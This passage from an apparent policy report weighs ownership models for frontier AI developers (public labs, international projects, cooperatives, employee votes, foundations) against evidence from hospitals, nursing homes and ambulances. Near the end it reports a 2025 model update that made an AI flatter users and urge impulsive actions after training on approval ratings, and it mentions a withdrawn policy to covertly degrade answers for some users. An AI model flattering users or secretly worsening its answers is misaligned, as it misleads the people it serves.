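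| Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight allies; others can buy in | Sale of shares | By shares; the US has 52% | The project; each founder keeps an encrypted part of the model | Members, plus cheap but restricted use for countries that stop frontier training |

Bostrom ranks projects of this kind below his own model, partly because they would take years to set up.

### Speed and pay

Tan and colleagues acknowledge the problems public laboratories face. Some have the world's most powerful supercomputers, but they also have layers of bureaucracy, a strong fear of copyright lawsuits and few people who know how to turn a model into a product. Slow procurement is another problem. If a ministry takes two years to approve an order for AI chips, its laboratory starts work with equipment that its competitors are already replacing.

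Schneier and Sanders answered this objection in 2023. They accepted that public AI might be slower and of lower quality, but thought broader access to the technology was worth it. This answer is reasonable for a canton that needs a private translation service. It doesn't help a government that wants to stop depending on foreign frontier models, because the country's companies would keep buying those models as long as they were better. Staying at the frontier also costs more every year, and a legislature would have to approve the increases.

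Intelsat suggests that joint public projects can move quickly. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, though that first satellite had been ordered before the members signed their agreement. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system, and other companies built the satellites.

Forethought would likewise hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to develop the AI. That would largely solve the pay problem, because the companies would set the salaries. But the people who knew how to train the model would work for those companies, and the governments would depend on what they chose to explain. Schneier and Sanders rejected licensing private models for much the same reason.

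### Who decides how a public model answers

A government pays the people who decide how a public model handles questions about abortion or immigration. For sensitive topics, the Apertus team used a Swiss AI Charter based on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. The technology news site The Decoder reports that a second AI model checked Apertus's answers against those values. Few people would object to those values, but the same method would work with a charter that required praise for the president. State censorship already affects how some Chinese models answer.

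The Swiss protect against this mainly by publishing. Critics can read the charter and inspect the training data, and anyone who dislikes the result can retrain the model with different rules. This protection lasts only as long as the government keeps publishing. People who distrust a public option can also use a private model instead. If the US nationalised OpenAI and Anthropic, its citizens would lose much of that choice.

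When several states are involved, the Airbus design handles disagreement best. Each country would finish training its own model, so French ministers could still influence the model French citizens used but could not decide how the Japanese one discussed nuclear power.

### One government with the strongest system

A public model far behind the frontier gives its government little new power, but the danger grows if the project succeeds. A leader who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Their refusal would matter less if AI systems could do much of their work and obeyed whoever controlled them.

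Forethought argues that an international project would constrain each country more than a purely American one would, and so reduce the risk of a dictatorship that relies on AI. It expects regulated private companies to spread power more widely than either. But it tentatively prefers an international project to private development, mainly because a project without competitors would be free to pause when its systems became dangerous.

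Part of the case for a coalition is statistical. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a majority of them is much less likely to want it than any single one. If each of nine leaders independently had a 5% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five did would be about 1 in 30,000. But the American president would have 52% of the vote, which is enough to carry ordinary decisions alone, so for those decisions the chance would still be 5%. Political moods also spread between countries, so the leaders' ambitions would not be independent.

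Forethought also proposes physical safeguards for this reason. The founders would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Each would also keep an encrypted part of the model, and nobody could reassemble the model without the consent of six founders. But half of the computing power would be in the United States, so the switches would protect the other members only if American officials could not find and disable them.

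Private control can concentrate power too. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues that a few companies already decide who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism. He prefers a research commons, with public and charitable funding and powerful computers open to scientists from many institutions. He concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest companies. A smaller budget would limit what the commons could build, but it would also make the commons a poor tool for anyone trying to seize power.

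By this standard, nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic is the riskiest of the proposals, because it would put two of the leading developers under one president. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to supervise the nationalised laboratories, but the Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress in June 2026. The head of a government agency would also find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse to help the Pentagon with surveillance. The best protection in their plan may be local or regional ownership of the data centres, which they proposed for other reasons, because a president who controlled the laboratories would still need computing power that belonged to somebody else.

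## The case for cooperatives of users, workers or data contributors

A cooperative is a business owned by the people who use it, work in it or supply it. Members usually have one vote each, however much money they put in. In much of the American West, for example, households buy their electricity from a cooperative. A cooperative AI developer could belong to its users, its staff, or the people whose writing and pictures it used as training data.

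The case for a cooperative is that users, workers and data contributors should set a model's aims because its behaviour affects them. Members who use their own assistant have no reason to make it flatter them or to fill it with advertising. They would also have a more direct say than citizens have over a public model, because they vote on only one business. Voters choose a government mainly for its policies on taxes, schools and war, so their views on chatbots hardly affect the result.

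The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests how existing frontier developers could move in this direction. Staff could have their own committees and a class of stock with extra votes. A rotating council of experts and ordinary people could hold a board seat or settle the most divisive questions. Juries of specialists would judge when a test result had crossed a threshold. Most of these ideas give people a say without making them owners, and managers could ignore a council whose decisions were not binding. *Shared Code* recommends cooperatives mainly for infrastructure shared by several organisations.

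### When members make good owners

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, developed the best-known theory of when such ownership works. His book *The Ownership of Enterprise* argues that investors are the best owners in some industries but not in others. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann 2006) explains that a firm deals with lenders, workers, suppliers and customers, and any of these groups could own it. The groups that don't own it depend on contracts, so the firm may overcharge them, hide poor quality or raise prices once they can't easily leave. Owning the firm protects a group from this, but owners have to bear losses, watch the managers and agree with each other.

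The best owner is the group *j* that makes this total smallest:

total cost = *G*(*j*) + the sum of *K*(*i*, *j*) over every group *i*

*G*(*j*) is the cost of governing the firm when group *j* owns it, and *K*(*i*, *j*) is what group *i* loses by dealing with that firm through contracts. Suppose investors own an AI developer. Each year, governing it costs them $1 billion and customers lose $4 billion to high prices and hidden faults, for a total of $5 billion. If the customers owned it, they would avoid the $4 billion loss. But if their disagreements cost $3 billion and nervous lenders charged an extra $6 billion, the total would be $9 billion, and investors would be the better owners.

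Hansmann thinks disagreement among owners is often the decisive drawback of shared ownership. Most American farm marketing cooperatives handle a single crop, even though handling several would spread their risks, because wheat growers and orange growers want different things. Firms with many owners nearly always restrict ownership to one group with similar interests.

The formula counts only people who deal with the firm, so it leaves out the outsiders whom Anthropic's trust is meant to protect. A cooperative of users would leave them out too, because a model affects many more people than belong to any cooperative. The members might even vote for weaker safeguards, because the model's refusals would annoy them while strangers suffered most of the harm.

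### Four groups of possible owners

A century ago, American farmers couldn't tell what was in a bag of fertilizer. Investor-owned producers took advantage of them, so farmers set up their own suppliers. AI users are in a similar position, because they can't easily tell whether a chatbot's financial advice favours an advertiser. But investor-owned fertilizer companies recovered once federal disclosure rules let farmers check quality, and similar rules might protect AI users more cheaply than ownership would. Users also disagree more than wheat growers do. A parent may want a model to refuse requests that a novelist wants it to accept. A vote would leave one of them unhappy, but two competing companies could serve both.

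Employees own many law and accounting firms. Hansmann's preferred explanation is that ownership protects professionals from an employer who knows their abilities better than other employers do and could underpay them. These firms are also easy to govern, since partners do similar work and the firm needs little capital. Leading AI researchers need less protection because competitors are eager to hire them. Their employers also need enormous amounts of capital. Many investment banks moved from partnership to outside shareholders, perhaps partly because they needed more capital.

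People whose data went into a model have the weakest position, because developers often took their work without a contract. As owners, they could demand payment or set conditions. But hundreds of millions of people each contributed a tiny amount, and they want different things. A novelist may want her books removed, while a Wikipedia volunteer may want the widest possible use. A cooperative with a narrower membership has a better chance of working. *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI* (Scholz and Tortorici, 2025) gives the example of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data.

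Business customers fit the theory best. Bank of America created the Visa card and licensed it to other banks, which worried that Bank of America could exploit them once they had committed to the card. Their resistance limited the card's growth, so Bank of America sold the network to them. A company that builds its products on one AI developer's model has the same worry. Business customers are also fewer than individual users, know more about what they are buying and have more money.

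CU Times (2026) reported the launch of CUltivate, an AI platform trained on the American credit union industry's own material. It is designed so that credit unions, which are themselves cooperatives, own most of it. A committee of credit union leaders oversees the choice of data and changes to the model. These owners can agree on aims such as protecting members' privacy and following banking rules, but they would find it much harder to agree on the aims of a general-purpose model.

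### What each member would have to pay

Even if its members agreed on everything, a cooperative would have to raise the money, and it can't offer investors more votes for buying more shares, as an ordinary company can. If 10 million members shared the cost equally, each would pay $1,000 to raise $10 billion, or about $11,800 to match the roughly $118 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026.

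Many members couldn't pay $10,000. If half of them could afford only $100, the other half would have to put in $19,900 each and would still get only one vote. If every member paid $100, the cooperative would need a billion members. These sums would also be raised only once, and a frontier developer needs more money every time it trains a larger model.

Members of an AI cooperative would get less for their money than investors do, because cooperative shares can often be sold only at their original price. Someone who put $10,000 into a successful cooperative would get a better or cheaper assistant but no capital gain. They could probably use the same assistant without joining, so most people would wait for others to pay.

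Worker cooperatives have far fewer members to share the cost. Mondragon, a group of cooperatives based in Spain's Basque Country, is among the largest in the world. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the group had an average workforce of 71,415, sales of €11.3 billion and profits of €619 million. It invested €406 million that year, less than half a percent of what Anthropic raised. To raise $100 billion, Mondragon would need $1.4 million from each worker.

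### Other sources of money

A cooperative could sell investors shares without votes, as Anthropic has. But Anthropic's investors have some protection because its founders own the same kind of claim on its profits and want that claim to grow in value. In a cooperative, the voting members would be customers who wanted low prices. They could set prices at cost, and the outside shareholders would receive nothing. Investors would probably ask for a guaranteed dividend or a veto over prices, and either would limit the members' control.

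Borrowing keeps the votes with the members but makes the cooperative fragile. At 8% interest, a $100 billion loan would cost each member $800 a year. If lenders wanted their money back within three years, because AI chips soon go out of date, repaying the principal would add more than $3,300 per member each year. Hansmann also points out that long-term lenders must worry that a borrower will gamble with their money, since they bear much of the loss if the gamble fails. He sees this as the main reason so many companies are owned by investors, an arrangement he describes as a cooperative of people who supply capital.

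A government could match members' contributions. If it put in nine dollars for every dollar from members, 10 million members contributing $1,000 each could raise $100 billion. But the government would have supplied $90 billion of that and would surely want some control in return.

Cooperatives could also split the cost of one model, as groups of states might. If 100 cooperatives with 100,000 members each wanted a $10 billion model, it would cost each member $1,000 if they trained one together and $100,000 if each cooperative trained its own. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched a platform in 2026 that is meant to let institutions in different places train frontier models together. The Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) observes that most of the world now downloads open models without shaping how developers make them. A cooperative that adapts a free model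 has the same problem, because someone else has already made most of the important choices.

### BLOOM and Transkribus

The best-known attempt to build a large model collectively was BigScience, which ran from 2021 to 2022. Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers, many of them volunteers, and the French state supplied roughly €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. The project built BLOOM, which covered 46 human languages and had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. BigScience published it in July 2022 under a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses.

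BigScience showed that a large, loosely organised group could agree on a model's data, languages and licence. It was not a cooperative, because the volunteers owned no shares and a public grant provided the computing. It also had no permanent income. ChatGPT appeared four months after BigScience released its model, BLOOM. OpenAI went on to raise billions, while BigScience never produced a larger successor.

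READ-COOP, an Austrian cooperative, has lasted longer by focusing on a much narrower task, turning images of old handwriting into text with its Transkribus software. In *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) report that they searched for a year and found no other cooperative that openly developed and hosted its own AI for others to use. Terras sits on READ-COOP's board and several co-authors work there, so their favourable view of it is partly an assessment of their own work.

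European Union grants of €10.6 million paid for the software before the cooperative took it over in 2019. An individual buys a €250 share for one vote. Institutions pay €1,000 a vote and can hold at most five votes, however much they invest. By October 2024 the cooperative had 36 staff, many of them part-time. Its income came mostly from selling the service, and membership fees alone could not support it. A frontier AI cooperative that charged €250 a member would raise only €2.5 billion even with 10 million members.

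The members have had some effect on what READ-COOP does. It reinvests its profits in the software and gives free credits to students, and managers consulted members before changing prices. Archives that share their transcriptions help train models they then use, so they gain from contributing data in a way that most people who write web pages do not. But some researchers criticise READ-COOP for keeping its core models closed. Terras and colleagues reply that publishing them could threaten the cooperative's income, a reason for secrecy that a company's owners can also have.

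Most of READ-COOP's users have not become members. In February 2026, it had 271 members and more than 500,000 registered users, according to InovaCoop, a Brazilian site about cooperative innovation. The share of members attending the annual meeting, in person or by proxy, fell from 62% in 2020 to 29% in 2025, although the number attending rose from 34 to 75. Terras and colleagues note that attendance at most cooperatives is far lower. In a cooperative with 10 million members, a small organised group could probably decide most votes.

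READ-COOP also faces competition from much larger developers. In *State of Transkribus* (2026), the cooperative's board said that general-purpose models were moving into a field where specialised ones had long had the advantage.

### Who counts as a member

Mondragon shows that a cooperative can be large and pursue something besides profit. Its cooperatives put at least 13% of their profits into shared funds that help the ones losing money, and they move workers from struggling businesses to healthier ones. *Inter Cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon* (Arando and Arenaza Bengoa, 2018) describes how these arrangements helped the area avoid mass unemployment when Fagor Electrodomésticos, Mondragon's household appliance maker, went bankrupt in 2013.

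Non-members get much less from a cooperative. An older article in Global Dialogue, a sociology magazine, reported that Mondragon controlled about 100 foreign subsidiaries and joint ventures whose workers were ordinary employees, and that only a third of all its employees were members. An AI cooperative could likewise employ data labellers abroad without making them members. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Reflections on the Cooperative AI Conference*, which favours cooperative AI, acknowledges that cooperatives sometimes grow by becoming more capitalist than cooperative.

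### Employees with votes and shares

Employees can control a company without forming a cooperative. When the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it let staff hold shares with ten votes each. If every other share has one vote, staff need just over 9% of the shares for a majority of the votes. At the delivery company UPS, employees have 64% of the votes with about 15% of the shares. In *Who should control AI?*, Griffin (2025) argues that AI developers should copy this, because employees understand the technology and are often the first to expose wrongdoing. But Ginkgo's founders still owned most of its employee stock in 2025, so for now the arrangement mainly gives power to them.

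Anthropic's staff own enough of the company for such a plan to work. According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), its roughly 5,300 employees hold shares worth $232 billion, or about 15% of the company. If their shares carried ten votes each and all others carried one, employees would have around 65% of the votes. Their average holding is $44 million, but if the total includes the seven founders, whose shares are worth about $140 billion, the average for everyone else is about $17 million.

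If a safety delay reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, an employee with $17 million of stock would lose $170,000. In Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's voting model, that employee would still support the delay if it clearly prevented $100 billion of harm, unless they cared almost nothing about strangers. But the harm is rarely clear in advance, and someone who stands to lose $170,000 has a reason to believe it is small.

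Griffin counts the 2023 staff revolt that returned Sam Altman to OpenAI as an example of employees holding the company to account. But a share sale was pending, so nobody can tell how much the staff were motivated by money, loyalty or disagreement with the board. The Collective Intelligence Project supports more power for staff, but warns that they can't always be relied on to act in the public interest when a few of them stand to make a lot of money.

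Staff could instead have votes that don't depend on shares. In Germany's largest companies, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. Directors elected by workers would answer to people who care about their jobs and pay but need not own any stock. If AI developers also stopped giving staff shares, they would have to offer researchers enough cash to compete with companies that still offered shares, which would be expensive.

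## Whether owners change an organisation's goals: evidence from other industries

Most proposals for new owners assume that changing the owner would change how a frontier developer behaves. There are too few such developers to test this statistically. But investors, charities and governments have all run hospitals, nursing homes and ambulance services for decades, and researchers have compared how their patients fared.

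### Why a private owner may cut too much

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, imagine a government that can either employ a manager to run a service, such as a prison, or pay a contractor who controls the building. A contract can fix the number of meals a day, but it can't cover every situation in which a guard might use force, so whoever controls the prison decides what the contract leaves open.

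The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving the service. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but also lowers quality, by an amount worth *b*(*e*) to society. Improvements are worth β(*i*), after subtracting what they cost to carry out. Society's net gain is

*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + β(*i*) − *e* − *i*

A contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, so it keeps all the savings and ignores the lost quality. To earn anything from an improvement, it has to persuade the government to pay more, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore tries to maximise

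*c*(*e*) + ½β(*i*) − *e* − *i*

A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so the lost quality enters the bargaining. But the government could replace the employee and still use part of the idea. If λ is the fraction of the idea's value that depends on the employee staying, the employee tries to maximise

½λ × [*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + β(*i*)] − *e* − *i*

The contractor has a stronger incentive to cut costs and, unless λ is 1, to improve the service. Either arrangement can be better for society. Suppose, in millions of dollars, that effort *e* on cutting costs saves 20√*e*, effort *i* on improving the service produces improvements worth 20√*i*, and λ is 0.8. The contractor keeps cutting until another dollar of effort saves only a dollar. By then it has spent $100 million and saved $200 million. Whether society benefits depends on how much quality is lost for each dollar saved.

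| Who runs it | Quality lost per $1 saved | Savings | Quality lost | Improvements | Effort | Society's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor | 90 cents | 200 | 180 | 100 | 125 | −5 |
| Public employee | 90 cents | 8 | 7 | 80 | 16 | 65 |
| Contractor | 10 cents | 200 | 20 | 100 | 125 | 155 |
| Public employee | 10 cents | 72 | 7 | 80 | 29 | 116 |

In this model, public ownership is worth $70 million more than private contracting when each dollar saved destroys 90 cents' worth of quality, and $39 million less when it destroys 10 cents' worth. The two are equal at about 46 cents. The public employee does less damage than the contractor only because someone else has to approve the employee's cuts, not because the employee is kinder.

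Hart and colleagues conclude that governments should generally contract out rubbish collection, where cost-cutting does little damage. They say the same of weapons production, because the buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and new designs matter a great deal. They make a reasonable case for public prisons. In Tennessee, one private prison reported 214 injuries to staff and prisoners over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state's evaluators still rated all three highly, partly because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

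Competition can remove the incentive to make harmful cuts if customers can judge quality for themselves and choose among many suppliers, because a supplier that lowers quality then has to lower its price too. Hart and colleagues think competition could work for schools but much less well for hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money.

### Ambulances in Stockholm

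This theory is hard to test because sicker or poorer people may end up with one kind of provider. Ambulances in Stockholm County avoid most of this problem, because public and private crews both work there and patients are assigned to them in a way that is close to random. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, found that the private ambulances cost less and did better on measures written into their contracts, such as response time. But patients who got a private ambulance were 1.4% more likely to die within three years, or about 420 more deaths a year. The evidence suggested that the companies had saved money in ways that lowered staff quality.

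This closely matches what the theory predicts, including the better results on everything the contract measured. A sceptic could reply that the county simply wrote a bad contract. IFN, a Swedish research institute, is using a later change in Stockholm's bidding rules to study whether stricter requirements and more expert buyers can fix the problem.

Other Swedish evidence points the opposite way. In *Privatization and quality*, Bergman, Johansson and colleagues (2016) compared death rates between 1990 and 2009 where local authorities did and did not open elderly care to private providers. They found that mortality improved after the opening. Competition increased at the same time, so the result doesn't show that private ownership would have helped by itself. Families may also have time to compare providers of elderly care, whereas someone having a heart attack can't choose between ambulances.

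### Private equity and nursing homes

The largest of these studies compares two kinds of profit-seeking owner. A private equity firm buys companies mainly with borrowed money, which the companies must repay, and usually sells them within three to seven years. Its managers typically keep 20% of the profits. They therefore have a stronger and more urgent reason to raise profits than an owner who plans to run a nursing home for decades.

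*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) identified 128 deals in which private equity firms bought 1,674 American nursing homes. The study followed 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. Most of these patients were staying for a few weeks after hospital treatment. It counted deaths during the stay and in the 90 days afterwards.

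A comparison of homes before and after a purchase, with other for-profit homes as a control, showed a rise in deaths of about 2%. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used patients' distance from the homes. People tend to choose a home nearby, at a median distance of 4.8 miles, so those who live closer to one owned by private equity are more likely to go there, for reasons that have little to do with how ill they are. Comparing patients on this basis, the researchers found that private equity ownership raised the death rate by about two percentage points, or 11%. They estimated that this amounted to roughly 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

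The 11% estimate applies most directly to people who choose a home because it is close, and Gupta and colleagues also found small benefits for some patients. They could not fully rule out that the firms had picked homes with unusual prospects, although they found no sign that deaths were rising before the purchases. Even so, the changes inside the homes are consistent with the result. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and interest payments more than tripled. The homes kept or increased their registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks, and deaths rose proportionally more among patients who were less ill to begin with.

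The nursing-home chain HCR ManorCare shows how the financing of a buyout can matter. The Carlyle Group bought the chain in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, so the homes had to pay rent on buildings they had owned. A Washington Post investigation found that care got worse after the sale, and the chain went bankrupt in 2018.

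There are exceptions here too. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, whose work Gupta and colleagues cite, found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced little. Homes owned by private equity also did as well as others, or better, during the Covid-19 pandemic. But patients are badly placed to make competition work, because the government pays about three-quarters of the average home's revenue, and earlier research found that published quality ratings had little or no effect on which home people chose.

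Every home in the study was run for profit, so it can't show that charities or governments would do better. But two for-profit owners can run the same home very differently, which makes "private ownership" too broad a category. For an AI developer, investors' terms and how soon they want their money back may matter as much as whether they are commercial.

### Hospitals that faced the same payments

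The best evidence directly comparing charities, companies and governments comes from California in the 1990s, when the state began making large extra payments to hospitals that treated many poor patients. A hospital qualified once its share of low-income patients, by the state's formula, passed 25%. The payments made it profitable to treat patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but poor patients with no insurance remained as unprofitable as before.

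We would expect a company to compete for the Medicaid patients and avoid the uninsured. A charity might treat more of both, or at least spend the new money on better care. Of the 397 general hospitals that operated throughout the period, 209 were private nonprofits, 104 were for-profit and 84 were public.

The nonprofit hospitals behaved much like the for-profit ones. Between 1990 and 1995, the nonprofits' share of Medicaid patients rose from 45% to 56%, and the for-profits' share from 12% to 15%. The public hospitals' share fell from 43% to 29%, while their share of uninsured patients rose from 38% to 48%. The nonprofits and for-profits did not differ significantly in how strongly they responded to the payments, once differences between hospitals were taken into account.

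Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals also used the money in much the same way. For every $100 in extra payments, a nonprofit's net worth rose by about $85 and a for-profit's by about $100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both put most of the money into financial assets, and neither spent noticeably more on care or new equipment. The rule against paying profits to owners didn't make the nonprofits spend the money on patients.

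Public hospitals received most of the payments, but the local governments that owned them cut their own subsidies by about the same amount, so the hospitals had nothing extra to spend. This gave their managers little reason to attract Medicaid patients. Infant deaths, one of the outcomes most likely to respond to better care, fell no faster in the areas that gained most from the programme.

Public ownership still made a difference, because public hospitals treated the uninsured patients whom other hospitals avoided. In 1990, 14.5% of public hospitals' patients had no insurance, compared with 6.2% at nonprofit hospitals and 7.5% at for-profit ones. A government that owns an organisation can therefore ensure that it serves people who bring in no money, but it can also take away the funds meant to help them.

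However, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (Duggan, 2000), which studies the same payments, finds that nonprofits with many for-profit hospitals nearby responded significantly more than those with few to the chance of earning money from Medicaid patients. Differences in how short of money the nonprofits were did not explain this. The make-up of their governing boards also varied with the local market, which Duggan takes as support for the idea that for-profit rivals make nonprofits more profit-oriented.

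### Companies that foundations own

Companies controlled by industrial foundations look more like OpenAI. They include two Danish companies, the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit with no owners. Its founder has usually given it shares in an existing business and a charter that requires it to keep the business going. The foundation has no private owners who can demand dividends, and the founder's descendants can't sell the company.

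Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies relied less on debt, and their ratio of equity to assets was 11 percentage points higher after adjustment for size and performance. Their managers also stayed longer, and the companies had an estimated 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for the others.

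Foundation-owned companies and others differed much less in how they ran the business day to day. Thomsen and colleagues used an index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1, based on measures such as research spending, investment and employment. Foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and the others 0.46, and the gap shrank to about 0.01 after adjustment. It was statistically significant, but probably too small for a customer or worker to notice.

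There is reason to be cautious about the survival figures too. Founders normally give a foundation a company that has already done well, so these companies might have lasted longer under any owner. Nine Danish foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, also helped pay for the research, although the grants guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom.

Foundation ownership doesn't seem to have made companies less profitable. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found that among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, those with foundation owners did slightly better than the rest. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of evidence from several countries, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise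 Foundations*, say that research on the subject is still limited.

These nonprofit foundations can use their power as owners to remove most of a company's board. In October 2025, seven of Novo Nordisk's directors, including the chair, announced that they would leave after a dispute with the Novo Nordisk Foundation over how quickly to renew the board. The foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company. The foundation's main complaint was commercial, as its chair thought the old board had been too slow to react to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs.

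That is less surprising because a Danish foundation's most important goal is usually to preserve the company, and a company that loses its market may not survive. Thomsen and colleagues found that managers' departures rose more sharply after a loss at foundation-owned companies than at family-owned ones. OpenAI's Foundation has a broader purpose, which could require it to hold the company back. The Danish evidence supports the view that a nonprofit can control a large business for generations, but it is of little use in judging whether the nonprofit would make that business give up sales for the public's sake.

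### What carries over to frontier AI

Across these industries, a change of owner mattered most when quality was hard to check and the owner could keep the money saved by lowering quality. An organisation's legal status mattered less. California's nonprofits acted like companies when offered the same payments, and OpenAI's nonprofit has twice accepted a new structure because the business needed capital.

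Quality is also hard to check in frontier AI. A customer can see whether a model's code runs, but not how thoroughly the developer looked for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Like a nursing assistant's hours, safety testing costs money every month, and a developer that cuts it may face no consequences for years.

The theory's warning is stronger when outsiders can be harmed. Hart and colleagues assume that cutting costs never destroys more value than it saves, which may be reasonable for prison meals but is doubtful for safety tests on a model that criminals could use. Competition would not correct this, because a developer loses no sales when its model harms people who were never its customers. A nursing home's patients, by contrast, can at least in principle go elsewhere.

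Other features of AI favour private owners. The theory gives contractors an advantage where new ideas matter a great deal, as they do in AI but not in nursing care, which changes slowly. This advantage is uncertain, because the theory covers only improvements that are good for society. A model that can work alone for a week is better for the customer who pays for it, but it may also be more useful to a criminal, and a private developer would have strong reasons to build it either way.

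Markets for AI are also much less local. A patient recovering from surgery is unlikely to move to a nursing home 50 miles away, while a company that dislikes one developer's model can often switch to another's within days. Commercial owners should therefore do better in AI than in nursing homes on what customers notice, such as errors, speed and price. The evidence from ambulances is probably a better guide to harm that customers don't notice or don't suffer.

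The foundation-owned companies are a poor guide to how an AI developer could raise money, because they tend to pay for growth out of their own earnings and avoid selling shares that would dilute the foundation's control. Thomsen and colleagues point out that raising more capital than the foundation can supply may be expensive for them. A brewery can grow out of its earnings for a century, but an AI developer that waited until it had earned the cost of its next model would fall behind those that sold shares to pay for theirs. The nursing-home figures don't transfer directly to AI either, since the leading developers have raised much of their money by selling shares, not by taking on heavy debt for a quick resale.

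California's public hospitals are a better warning for public AI because their problem had little to do with medicine. If a national AI laboratory started earning $100 million a year from licences, the finance ministry could cut its grant by the same amount, leaving it with no more to spend on its users. Its managers would learn to please the ministry. A budget fixed by law for several years would help, as long as the legislature could not easily reopen it.

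The theory is least reliable where it assumes that the government acts for the public. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption only for corruption and for favours to groups such as unions. They argue that armed forces should be public because a private owner could threaten to withhold weapons in an emergency. A frontier developer might gain similar power if a country's defence depended on its models. But public ownership would also remove a private owner's freedom to refuse the government, which Anthropic used when it refused the Pentagon.

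Researchers found the harm in nursing homes because they had data on millions of patients and a clear outcome to count. Nobody will have comparable data on AI disasters, and waiting for it would be a mistake. In both the nursing homes and the ambulances, the harm coincided with cheaper or fewer staff, which an outsider could have observed long before anyone analysed the deaths. The equivalent at an AI developer would be the number of people who test models for danger, their experience, and the computing power and time they get before a release. An investor could ask for those figures every year to see whether a change of owner had changed the developer's priorities.

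## Whether the source of money shows in how models behave

Researchers had to wait for years of death records to learn how new owners affected nursing homes. AI models are easier to examine because anyone can ask two of them the same question and compare the answers. If a funder's interests affect a model, the answers should show some trace of that influence.

### How a commercial interest could reach a model

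An investor's interests usually reach a model through other people's decisions. Suppose a developer sells advertising and earns more when people spend longer talking to its model. Its managers start tracking how many messages each user sends. Researchers look for training methods that raise that number, and the model learns to end its replies with a tempting question. This can happen without anyone intending harm. A published rule against such questions would prevent them only if someone tested the model for them.

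OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training step. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. Their relative weights affect which responses the model learns to give.

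A user might want to leave a steady job to sell an invention that won't work. An honest reply might score 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on quality alone. If the developer adds approval with a weight of *w*, the totals become 0.8 + 0.5*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.5.

### The update that flattered users

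In a similar case, OpenAI rolled out an update on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

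Before the launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update. By Sunday, April 27, it could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches, even when the numbers looked good.

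This is good evidence that a measure of what users like can make a model worse for them, but much weaker evidence about investors' influence. ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time, a nonprofit controlled the company, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a shareholder asked for a more agreeable model. A public laboratory that trained on thumbs-up ratings could make the same mistake. Commercial pressure might explain why OpenAI trusted the ratings over its own testers, but so might overconfidence in numbers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* proposes to fix the problem by giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would also suit a company that wants people to renew their subscriptions.

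### Advertising in ChatGPT

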